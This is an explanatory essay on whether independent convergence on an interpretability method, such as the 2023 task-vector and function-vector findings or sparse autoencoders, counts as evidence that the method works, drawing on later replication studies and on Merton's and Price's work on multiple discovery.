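# When independent convergence on an interpretability method is evidence that it works

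## What interpretability methods are and why agreement on them seems to matter

Interpretability research studies what neural networks represent internally and how they turn inputs into outputs. An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns a claim about what it represents or computes. More than once, separate research teams have arrived at the same method at about the same time. In 2023, two teams published closely similar techniques for splitting a language model's internal state into readable parts, and *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, written by a member of one team, described the overlap as "a form of replication". Such agreement can suggest that a method works, but how strongly depends on what the teams shared beforehand and what checks their results had to pass.

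### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. An input, such as a sentence or a photograph, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Developers choose that algorithm, but nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network solves its task (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

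Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron (a single unit of a layer, holding one number) at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But the recordings are hard to interpret. The same text describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

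If single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding a network, another is needed, and most current work uses features. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. One can plot the state of a layer of 512 neurons as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, where a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. The further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues say that the direction should not only predict when a concept is present, but that changing it should also change the network's behaviour accordingly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

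Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping their directions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more at nearly right angles. If only a few features are present in any one input, the overlaps cause little confusion. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) offers superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would then take part in many features. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even when the features do not outnumber the neurons. They add that techniques inspired by superposition can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

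### Four methods

A saliency map is a picture showing which parts of an input mattered for a network's output. For an image classifier, the usual method computes, for each pixel, how much the score for an answer such as "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly. The pixels with the largest values appear brightest. The map does not show how the network gets from the input to the output.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a value inside a model and observes how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give a simple example. A model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" and "the capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher copies the activations at one location from the Italian run into the French run, then lets the rest of the computation run as usual. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that location carries information that distinguishes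 the two answers. The test can't detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to shift its behaviour. To find one for refusal, researchers often average the activations over prompts that a model refuses to answer, then subtract the average over matched prompts that it does answer. While the model runs, they replace the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is applied. Experiments that Barez and colleagues review found that such a vector can strongly raise or lower the rate of refusals. This is good evidence that the vector has a causal influence on refusal, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because adding the vector may affect several features together or change the behaviour by an unintended route.

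A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a large set of candidate features, few of them active at once. It turns the activations $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$ as $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes nonzero entries in the list, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this technique to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs on which each candidate feature is most active and labels it.

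### The missing answer key

Researchers can test an image classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels. They have no such answer key for checking whether a certain direction in a language model represents refusal, or whether a certain layer contains a particular set of 4,000 features. The network's weights fully specify its computation, but not in a form that lets researchers check whether an explanation is correct. Sharkey and colleagues observe that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation of a network's parts from one that is merely plausible.

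Researchers have deliberately built some exceptions. They can set the weights of a toy network by hand, or compile a short program into weights, and then check whether a method recovers the known program. *Pando* (2026) applies this approach to models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree, so researchers can score a method by how well it helps them predict what the model will do. A good score on such a network is encouraging, but it only partly carries over to a large model that learned its own solution and may organise it quite differently.

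Even careful explanations of networks of that second kind can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe the study of small networks trained on group operations, a type of problem from abstract algebra. Three teams reverse-engineered these networks in detail. The first proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned, the second argued that this account was incomplete and offered another, and the third showed that both were incomplete. The survey leaves open whether such explanations have an objective right answer, since several descriptions at different levels may fit the same observations.

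So researchers look for indirect signs of success. They check whether the method reconstructs the activations accurately, whether its labels make sense to a reader, whether those labels predict how the network behaves on new inputs, and whether editing the supposed feature changes the output in the expected way. Each check provides some evidence but can mislead. Readable labels are probably the weakest evidence. According to Sharkey and colleagues, looking at the inputs that most activate a direction tends to yield a plausible story even if the direction was chosen arbitrarily. In an experiment they describe, people who labelled directions in BERT, a 2018 language model, arrived at very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

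Accurate reconstruction is harder to fake, but it too has an alternative explanation. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a write-up of a weekend experiment, StefanHex at first took the SAE's success at compressing activations as solid evidence for superposition, but later wondered whether the data simply fall into clusters. If they do, any sensible clustering method should perform equally well. Accurate reconstruction also does not show that an SAE reproduces the model's computation, since it may compute the same activations in a different way.

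Researchers have controls for such doubts. A baseline is a simpler procedure that a method must beat to show it adds something. For an SAE, it could be clustering or the raw neurons. A randomization test runs the method on a network with scrambled weights or labels to see whether its output changes, because a picture that looks the same on a scrambled network can hardly show what the original network learned. These controls are less common than one would hope. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's habits, and *Pando* adds the subtler problem that a method may get credit for uncovering information a researcher could have gotten by asking the model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to meet the ordinary scientific standards of being falsifiable, reproducible and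 predictive.

Agreement between teams is one more indirect sign that a method works. Observing it takes no extra work, and it doesn't seem to depend on any single laboratory's judgment. Researchers already treat disagreement as a problem. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the field's recent history, lists among the disappointments of 2024 and 2025 that different teams mapping the same AI reported different results. If disagreement lowers confidence in a method, agreement must logically raise it, though possibly by a tiny amount.

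### Two readings of the same event

The sociologist Robert K. Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more researchers a "multiple", and one made only once a "singleton". He thought multiples were the normal case in science. An interpretability method that is, or appears to be, a multiple can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

On the first reading, unconnected people are unlikely to reach the same method unless it captures something real. Most of the countless ways to process a table of activations produce nothing a person can use, and a team that gets nothing usually drops the idea. A method that two teams both kept has therefore passed two separate tests, with different code and often on different networks. The structure of the networks would explain why both teams ended up with the same method, which would otherwise be a considerable coincidence. A precursor of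 the SAE lends this some support. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the 1990s applied the same principle of sparse components to photographs of natural scenes, and the components they obtained matched the activity of cells in the brain's visual cortex surprisingly well.

That history supports the second reading at least as well. People with the same papers, tools and standards for a good result will reach the same method whether or not it works. By the 2020s, sparse decomposition was a textbook technique with decades of literature. Once superposition had become the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, a procedure for finding more directions than neurons was an obvious next thing to try, and it would have been just as obvious if superposition were false. The two trials may also have been easy to pass. If both teams count readable labels as success, and arbitrary directions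 can produce readable labels, both will see success and publish.

What divides the readings is a question about the teams' checks: would they have come out badly if the method did not work? A likelihood ratio puts this in numbers. It is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the method works})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the method does not work})}$$

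A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the method works by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Both sides can accept that agreement is fairly likely if the method works. They differ over how likely agreement is if the method doesn't work. On the first reading that probability is small, and on the second it is nearly as high as if the method works.

### Independence and replication

"Independent" can mean two things when two research teams settle on the same method. Independence of origin means that neither team took the idea from the other. Independence of error means that, if the method does not work, one team's being misled does not make it more likely that the other is misled too. Suppose two neighbours who have never spoken to each other both tell a newcomer that the council has voted to close the swimming pool, and both read the news in the same paper. Their reports are independent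 in origin but not in error, because if the paper got the vote wrong, both neighbours are wrong. The second report adds only some assurance that the first neighbour did not misread the paper.

The two properties can also separate in the other direction. Suppose a third neighbour hears the news from the first and then looks up the council's minutes. Her report has no independence of origin, but it is worth far more than the second neighbour's, because a mistake in the newspaper would not have carried over into the minutes. In interpretability, the counterpart of the newspaper may be an influential earlier paper, a public model that everyone studies, or a common tool for scoring results. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, part of an online scheme for grading interpretability claims, applies the same idea to methods. However well the researchers carried out the work, a finding from one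 method holds only if that method's assumptions do, but a finding shared by methods with different assumptions can still hold if any one method's assumptions fail.

Replication, the SAE researcher's word, also has two senses, and psychologists have long disputed which kind supports a claim more strongly. A direct replication repeats a study as closely as possible to see whether the result recurs. For an SAE, that would mean training it again on the same layer of the same model with the same settings and checking whether the same features appear. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different procedures or materials, for instance by looking for sparse, readable features in another model or by using a technique that does not reward sparsity.

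## Stating what converged and what it is meant to show

The likelihood ratio still needs definitions of "agreement" and "the method works". Researchers use "convergence" for agreement between teams, between methods or between networks, and "works" can mean anything from "looks promising" to "beats every simpler alternative". A ratio calculated for one pair of meanings does not apply to another.

### Researchers, methods and networks

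Researchers converge when separate teams arrive at the same method, as the two SAE teams did in 2023. Methods converge when different procedures give the same result, even if a single researcher runs them all. For example, activation patching and a steering vector might both indicate that layer 14 of a model controls refusal. Networks converge when separately trained models end up with similar representations.

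The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks come to represent concepts in similar ways. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested a version of it in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They took SAEs for two language models, ran the same text through both, and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity matched it best. They then tested whether the features have the same arrangement relative to one another, as two maps of a city can match after one is rotated. They did not expect paired features to point in the same direction, since each model has its own coordinates.

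One of Lan and colleagues' scores measures how well two models' features line up after a linear transformation, with 1 as a perfect match. Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. A second score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. The similarity also covers only a minority of the features. The researchers dropped pairs that respond mostly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features matched the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. All the models they compared split text into the same units, and the main comparisons stayed within one family of models.

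None of this is evidence about researchers. One team can establish universality by itself, and many teams could adopt SAEs even if no two networks shared a feature. Lan and colleagues also used SAEs on both sides of their comparison, so they assumed that SAE features are worth comparing. Universality matters here indirectly. If networks do resemble one another, teams that study different models may agree because the same thing is present in both, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

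### Five meanings of "it works"

Someone who says that an interpretability method works may be making any of five claims. From weak to strong, they are:

1. The idea is worth trying. This needs a reason to expect success and a promising first result. That two teams chose the idea separately is some evidence in itself.
2. The procedure gives the same output when repeated. This needs a second run on the same network, with a new random seed or new example texts, and a comparison of the outputs. SAEs meet this standard only in part, since retraining one produces some different features.
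3. The output depends on what the network learned. This needs a comparison with a network that did not learn it, as in a randomization test.
4. The output identifies causes of behaviour. This needs an intervention. Adding the supposed cause should produce the behaviour, removing it should impair the behaviour, and changes of the same size elsewhere should do neither.
5. The method beats simpler baselines at a task. This needs a named task, a score, and a rival that gets the same information. For language models the rival is often just a well-written prompt.

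The claims are ordered roughly by how much someone could do with the method if each were true. They don't strictly build on one another, because a method can beat its baselines without identifying any causes. Agreement between two teams can support a claim only if their experiments were relevant to it. If neither team tried a baseline, their agreement is not evidence that the method beats one.

### Task vectors and function vectors

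In October 2023, two teams reported that a vector taken from the examples in a prompt can encode the task those examples demonstrate. Both were studying in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", a model answers "yellow".

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, split this process in two. They give the model some examples, followed by a dummy query such as "plum" and an arrow, and record the activations at that final arrow after a certain layer as the task vector. They then run the model again on only the real query, "corn", and an arrow. At the same layer, they replace the arrow's activations with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish. The dummy query keeps the real query out of the vector, and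 the second run contains no examples, so any information the model has about the task must come from the vector. They choose the best layer by testing several on a separate set of queries.

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither, their accuracy was only 10–20%. In a further test, the researchers showed a model examples of one task while inserting the vector for a conflicting task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

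Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector out of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. For each head $a$ they average its output at the last position over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar{a}^{t}$. Next they run the model on prompts $\tilde{p}$ with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer show a rule. They put the average back in for one head at a time and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

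$$\text{effect of head } a = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}^{t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Averaging this effect over tasks and prompts gives a ranking of the heads. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top-ranked set $A$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{t}$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, $A$ contains 10 of the 448 attention heads. The team adds the vector to the activations at the last position of a new prompt, at a layer about a third of the way through the model.

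On six tasks without examples, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so these figures are percentages of the queries it can answer with examples. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. With the antonym vector, GPT-J continued "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of x 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it.

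Todd and colleagues cite Hendel and colleagues' paper as concurrent work that had independently observed a "cousin" of function vectors. In their discussion of related work, Hendel and colleagues do not cite Todd and colleagues, but they cite a paper by Merullo and colleagues as a concurrent finding that one vector can encode a learned function. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, list five papers besides Hendel's that identified such a vector at around the same time, so this multiple discovery may include more than two papers.

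The two teams found different methods. Hendel's team takes the whole state of a layer from a single prompt (a task vector) and overwrites the state in a new run with it, while Todd's team sums the outputs of a few selected heads over many prompts (a function vector) and adds the result. Todd's team first tried something close to Hendel's vector, averaging a whole layer's activations at the last position and adding the result to a new run. On GPT-J without examples, this reached 9.5% accuracy, a sixth of what the function vector achieved. Hendel's team also used GPT-J and got far more out of a whole layer's state by overwriting instead of adding and by searching for the best layer. The tasks and scoring differ too, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the results clearly depend on details that the two teams did not share. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context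 Learning*, a 2026 paper, also distinguishes the two, treating task vectors as an alternative account to function vectors.

The teams did share a finding. After a model has read examples of a simple task, its activations at the last position in the early to middle layers contain a compact state that is often enough to make it perform the task on a new input. Separate researchers' methods converged on this result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) adds to the convergence with a later procedure, which selects heads using one pass through the model per prompt instead of Todd's search, and identifies the task-specific part of their output as a function vector.

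### Where such vectors fail

Both teams relied on the model responding to a single vector at some layer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks of the same simple type. They compared accuracy with a vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

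| Vector | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |

These rates overstate how well the vectors work, because da Silva and colleagues report whichever settings scored best. Even at those settings, some models did not respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Todd's assumption that a handful of heads carry the task also did not always hold. For country capitals in one Mistral model, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

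Other failures depend on the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated Hendel's procedure on Google's Gemma 3 models. It worked poorly on two of 14 simple tasks: counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three. The models became much better at counting with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. The procedure also worked poorly on both tasks in Qwen3, another developer's family of models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires a running tally, which the models may not condense into a single position.

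Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derived a failure from a theory of what the vector is. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one extra example, blended from the examples in the original prompt. In the simplified transformer they analyse, one example allows the model to estimate only a rank-one map from inputs to outputs, $W = uv^{\top}$. Such a map sends every input $x$ to a multiple of $u$, since $Wx = (v^{\top}x)\,u$, so all its outputs lie on one line. Now take a task that runs in both directions, such as changing small letters to capitals and capitals to small letters. The map must satisfy

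$$y = Wx \quad \text{and} \quad x = Wy,$$

which puts $x$ and $y$ on the same line. Applying the map twice must also lead back to the start, and that is possible only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. A rank-one map can copy or negate, but it cannot swap two unrelated things.

Llama 7B behaved much as the theory predicts. With a task vector, it converted 91% of lowercase letters to uppercase and 99% of uppercase letters to lowercase. When the task mixed the two directions, it scored 55%, about chance, although it scored 100% with the examples in the prompt. The task vector still worked for copying, at 98%, and for antonyms, which can be regarded as a kind of negation, at 73% compared with 83% with examples. This is a more demanding test than another demonstration on another model, because the theory predicted which tasks would fail and which would not.

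In-context learning does not always produce task vectors either. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as inferring a linear function from examples. Task vectors emerged only with a certain prompt format, and they were often weak. With the format Hendel's team had used, which puts an arrow-like symbol between input and output, the small models learned the tasks but showed no sign of a task vector. Yang and colleagues suspect that large language models have already learned what an arrow means and summarize the task there, whereas small models treat it only as a placeholder.

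In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether function vectors still work when the wording of the prompt changes. He computed them more simply, by subtracting the average activations without examples from the average with examples. Across 12 tasks and six models, vectors that worked with the wording they were extracted from usually worked about as well with another. Whether they worked at all depended heavily on the model. When the task was to name a word's category, accuracy was 8.5% in the base Llama 3.1 8B model and 90.2% in the base Gemma 2 9B model. The vectors worked best when a model could already do the task to some extent without examples, and Nadaf concludes that they redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

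### Expecting a mechanism in another model

If a vector works in Gemma and fails in Llama, a finding about one model is weaker evidence about the next than readers of the original papers might hope. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for generalizing from one model to another. Researchers study the models they have but cannot say which wider population those models represent. It is also unclear what would make a mechanism in one model "the same" as a mechanism in another.

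Trott proposes five respects in which two mechanisms can correspond. They may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations. He tested timing and depth on an easy case, attention heads that attend to the preceding word or word fragment. For each of four small Pythia models, he compared nine versions with the same design and training data but different random seeds. The heads emerged at very similar times, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their depth varied considerably more. So even near-identical models can agree in one respect and differ in another. Trott suggests looking for general mechanisms among those that, like these heads, clearly help a model predict the next piece of text, which is its training objective.

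His scheme makes the task-vector finding easier to state. Hendel's and Todd's teams both reported vectors that did the same job at a similar depth. Da Silva and colleagues found that the vectors did this job poorly in many models, and they found no stable depth. Nadaf's results suggest that the interactions can also differ. In Mistral, inserting a function vector often made the correct answer readable from the middle layers. For some tasks in Llama and Gemma, the vector steered the output successfully but left almost no readable trace in the intermediate layers. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that many language models contain states that can trigger a task than the claim that they carry out tasks through the same vector mechanism.

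### Which claims the task-vector convergence supports

The agreement of October 2023 easily supports the claim that the idea was worth trying. It is weaker evidence of repeatability, because neither team repeated the other's procedure. The evidence for repeatability comes from within each project and from later work. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task from different examples, and the vectors for one task clustered together. Li and colleagues got the procedure to work again on newer models. The design of the experiments almost guarantees that the results depend on what the network learned, since a network with scrambled weights could not name the capital of France whatever vector one inserted.

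The agreement is meaningful evidence about what causes the behaviour, because both teams intervened in the model and either intervention could have had no effect. But the experiments mostly show that inserting a vector is enough to produce the behaviour. They don't settle whether the model relies on the same thing when it reads examples normally. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came closer to answering that by removing heads. In 12 models, they replaced the output of selected heads with its average and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples, using tasks that had not been used to choose the heads. Removing the heads that make up function vectors lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Many researchers had thought induction heads were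 the main mechanism of in-context learning. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

This is good evidence that Todd's heads help to cause in-context learning, but it does not show that a single vector is the right description of what they transmit. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples in a prompt for Llama 3 8B and then restored part of the activations from a clean run. Restoring a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. The task information was compact, but for a family of related tasks it occupied far more than one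 direction. The 2023 teams' agreement could hardly have revealed this, because both looked for one vector, at one layer, on simple tasks.

The convergence gives almost no support to the claim about baselines. Both teams mainly compared their vectors with a model that had no useful examples, which is easy to beat. The natural comparison is a prompt with examples in it. In Dong's experiments on Llama 13B, a task vector without examples raised average accuracy from 10.3% to 72.3%. Without a vector, two examples in the prompt gave 72.9%, and four gave 81.5%. Inserting one task vector at the last arrow of the four-example prompt raised accuracy to 84.7%, and inserting one at every arrow raised it to 85.6%. But each vector came from a separate prompt with ten examples, so these combinations used much more information than the four-example prompt alone. A task vector may still save computation by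 shortening the prompt, but adding a few more examples is a strong alternative for improving accuracy.

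## What studies of multiple discovery do and do not show

Two teams published nearly the same finding, task vectors and function vectors, in the same month. Science has a long history of such cases. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Well-known examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas concluded that a discovery becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who makes it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, names Macaulay, Comte and Engels among those who had reached this idea earlier and finds its main ingredients in Francis Bacon, so the theory is itself an example of multiple discovery.

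### Merton's argument

Merton had set out his own version in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He thought the discoveries that needed explaining were those made only once, whereas people usually ask how two researchers could have made the same discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons.

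Merton began with discoveries that had only appeared to be singletons, or discoveries made just once. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many results unpublished, and later researchers found the same things without knowing of his work. Their discoveries passed for singletons until someone read his papers.

Merton then argued that when one researcher publishes first, others who are close to the same result read the paper and stop, usually without leaving a trace in the literature. The record therefore shows one discovery although several were under way. Finally, he pointed out that researchers hurry into print and guard unfinished work, which makes sense if they expect someone else to reach the same result soon. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

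Merton's 1963 paper gives many examples of scientists' concern with priority. When Darwin was about to lose his priority to Wallace, he complained that this seemed hard on him, and a few days later he called it miserable to care about priority. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber also examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Researchers had fought over priority in 92% of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggested that scientists may have come to expect others to make the same discoveries.

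The Cavendish case is solid, but it shows only that some apparent singletons were multiples. The rest of the argument is weaker. Nobody can count the researchers who gave up, and researchers who fear being overtaken may exaggerate the risk. The general thesis is also very hard to refute, since one can always claim that someone else would have made a singleton discovery. Merton conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". He also wrote that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed.

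Merton's explanation of why multiple discoveries happen is useful for judging a convergence. In his account, a discovery comes within reach when enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers have turned their attention to the problem. Two people who have never met may read the same literature and worry about the same gap in it. Merton took multiples as a sign that scientists far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces".

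Those forces may or may not lead towards the truth. Brooke describes two ways to read a multiple. In the first, enough evidence has accumulated that the idea follows almost irresistibly. A philosopher of science gave this reading of the tetrahedral carbon atom, which Le Bel and van 't Hoff proposed separately in 1874. In the second, the idea comes from society. Darwin and Wallace both came from a country full of industrial competition, and both remembered Malthus's writing on population at a critical moment. Only the first reading gives a reason to think the discoverers were right, and counting them does not show which reading applies, because either one explains why there were two.

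### The chance model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation in 1963. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one apple in a tree that holds 1,000. Some apples will get two or three hands, and many will get none. If researchers find ideas this way, some will make the same discovery even though nothing draws them to it.

The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If an idea has $\mu$ successful discoverers on average, the probability that it has exactly $k$ is

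$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^{k} e^{-\mu}}{k!} .$$

The formula suits cases with many attempts that each have a small chance of success. For example, 100 researchers with a 1% chance each give $\mu = 1$. With that mean, $P(0)$ and $P(1)$ are both $e^{-1}$, or 37%. So researchers miss 37% of ideas, find 37% once and find the remaining 26% more than once. Since nobody can list the missed ideas, the share of multiples among the discoveries actually made is

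$$\frac{1 - P(0) - P(1)}{1 - P(0)} = \frac{0.264}{0.632} \approx 42\% .$$

Price compared these predictions with Merton's 264 multiples.

| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 ideas if $\mu = 1$ | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The model matches Merton's data well for up to four discoverers. Beyond that, Merton counted more cases than the model predicts, perhaps because famous discoveries attract extra claimants.

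The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the chance model further and used it to argue against the view that discoveries are inevitable. If ripe ideas had five discoverers on average, researchers would miss fewer than 1% of them, and fivefold discoveries would be about twice as common as twofold ones. In Merton's collection, two thirds of the multiples have just two discoverers. An average of about one discoverer per idea fits much better, and it implies that researchers miss a little more than a third of ripe ideas.

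The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner replied in 1983 that the data fit better with a modified model, in which each discovery makes the next one less likely because news of it spreads. This is close to Merton's point about publication. Simonton then simulated several variants in 1986. In some, researchers learned of one another's successes and failures, and in others, ideas varied in how easy they were to find. The variants all gave the same distribution of twofold, threefold and larger multiples, but they differed in how many ideas nobody finds. A good fit to the lists therefore can't show which process produced them. The most helpful counts would be of ideas found by nobody and ideas found only once, which the lists leave out.

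The chance model's formula does not depend on whether an idea is true, and this is its most important feature for judging a convergence. If 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of making a particular mistake, at least two of them will also make it 26% of the time.

### How often researchers do the same work

A list of multiple discoveries shows that they happen but not how common they are, because its compilers went looking for them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole field instead. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when they answer, the risk per project is about 2.5%.

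Later measurements in biology are close to that. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database, usually before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without knowing it. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers took up. In 5.6% of cases, more than one paper introduced the same term in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high, since some of those papers share an author. He estimates that at most 0.02% of successful American patent applications led to a formal dispute over who had invented something first.

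These figures are far below the 42% that the chance model predicts with a mean of 1. To get multiples in only 2.9% of discoveries, $\mu$ would have to be about 0.06. The comparison is a little unfair to Merton, because the studies mostly count work done in the short period before the first publication, and he expected publication to stop other researchers from continuing. Clancy therefore asks what would happen if the first researcher dropped the idea. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may well rise as related knowledge grows. Even so, the estimate makes it seem doubtful that ordinary discoveries are inevitable.

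Evidence from wartime science supports the part of Merton's theory about shared knowledge. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied what happened when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Citations of enemy papers fell 85% from their prewar level, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. If what researchers found next depended only on nature, losing access to each other's journals should have had less effect.

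Overall, Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will be important, and rare for the rest. A coincidence that would be remarkable for an average paper is therefore much less remarkable when two interpretability teams are working on the problem everyone is talking about.

### Whether the discoveries are the same

Many items on the lists may not be multiples. In 1959, the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn examined one of the most famous, the discovery of the conservation of energy. He named twelve people who had grasped at least part of it in the first half of the nineteenth century or shortly after. Four (Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz) stated a general principle and backed it with numbers. Another four worked out that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, and the remaining four described the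 forces of nature as forms of a single force. Kuhn thought that most of them had not said the same thing, and that historians saw one discovery because they already knew the theory later scientists built from these ideas.

To explain why the pieces appeared together, Kuhn pointed to newly discovered processes that turn one kind of force into another, such as electricity into heat, and to a widespread interest in engines. But he also thought that several of the twelve had absorbed a German philosophical tradition in which nature is one connected whole. They expected to find a single force before they had good evidence for it. The expectation proved fruitful, but it would have explained their agreement equally well if it had been false.

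Later critics asked for stricter definitions. The economist Don Patinkin argued in 1983 that two people have made the same discovery only if it was the central message of each one's work, not a passing remark. He used this test to deny that other economists had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. Such a strict test would considerably shorten the lists of multiple discoveries.

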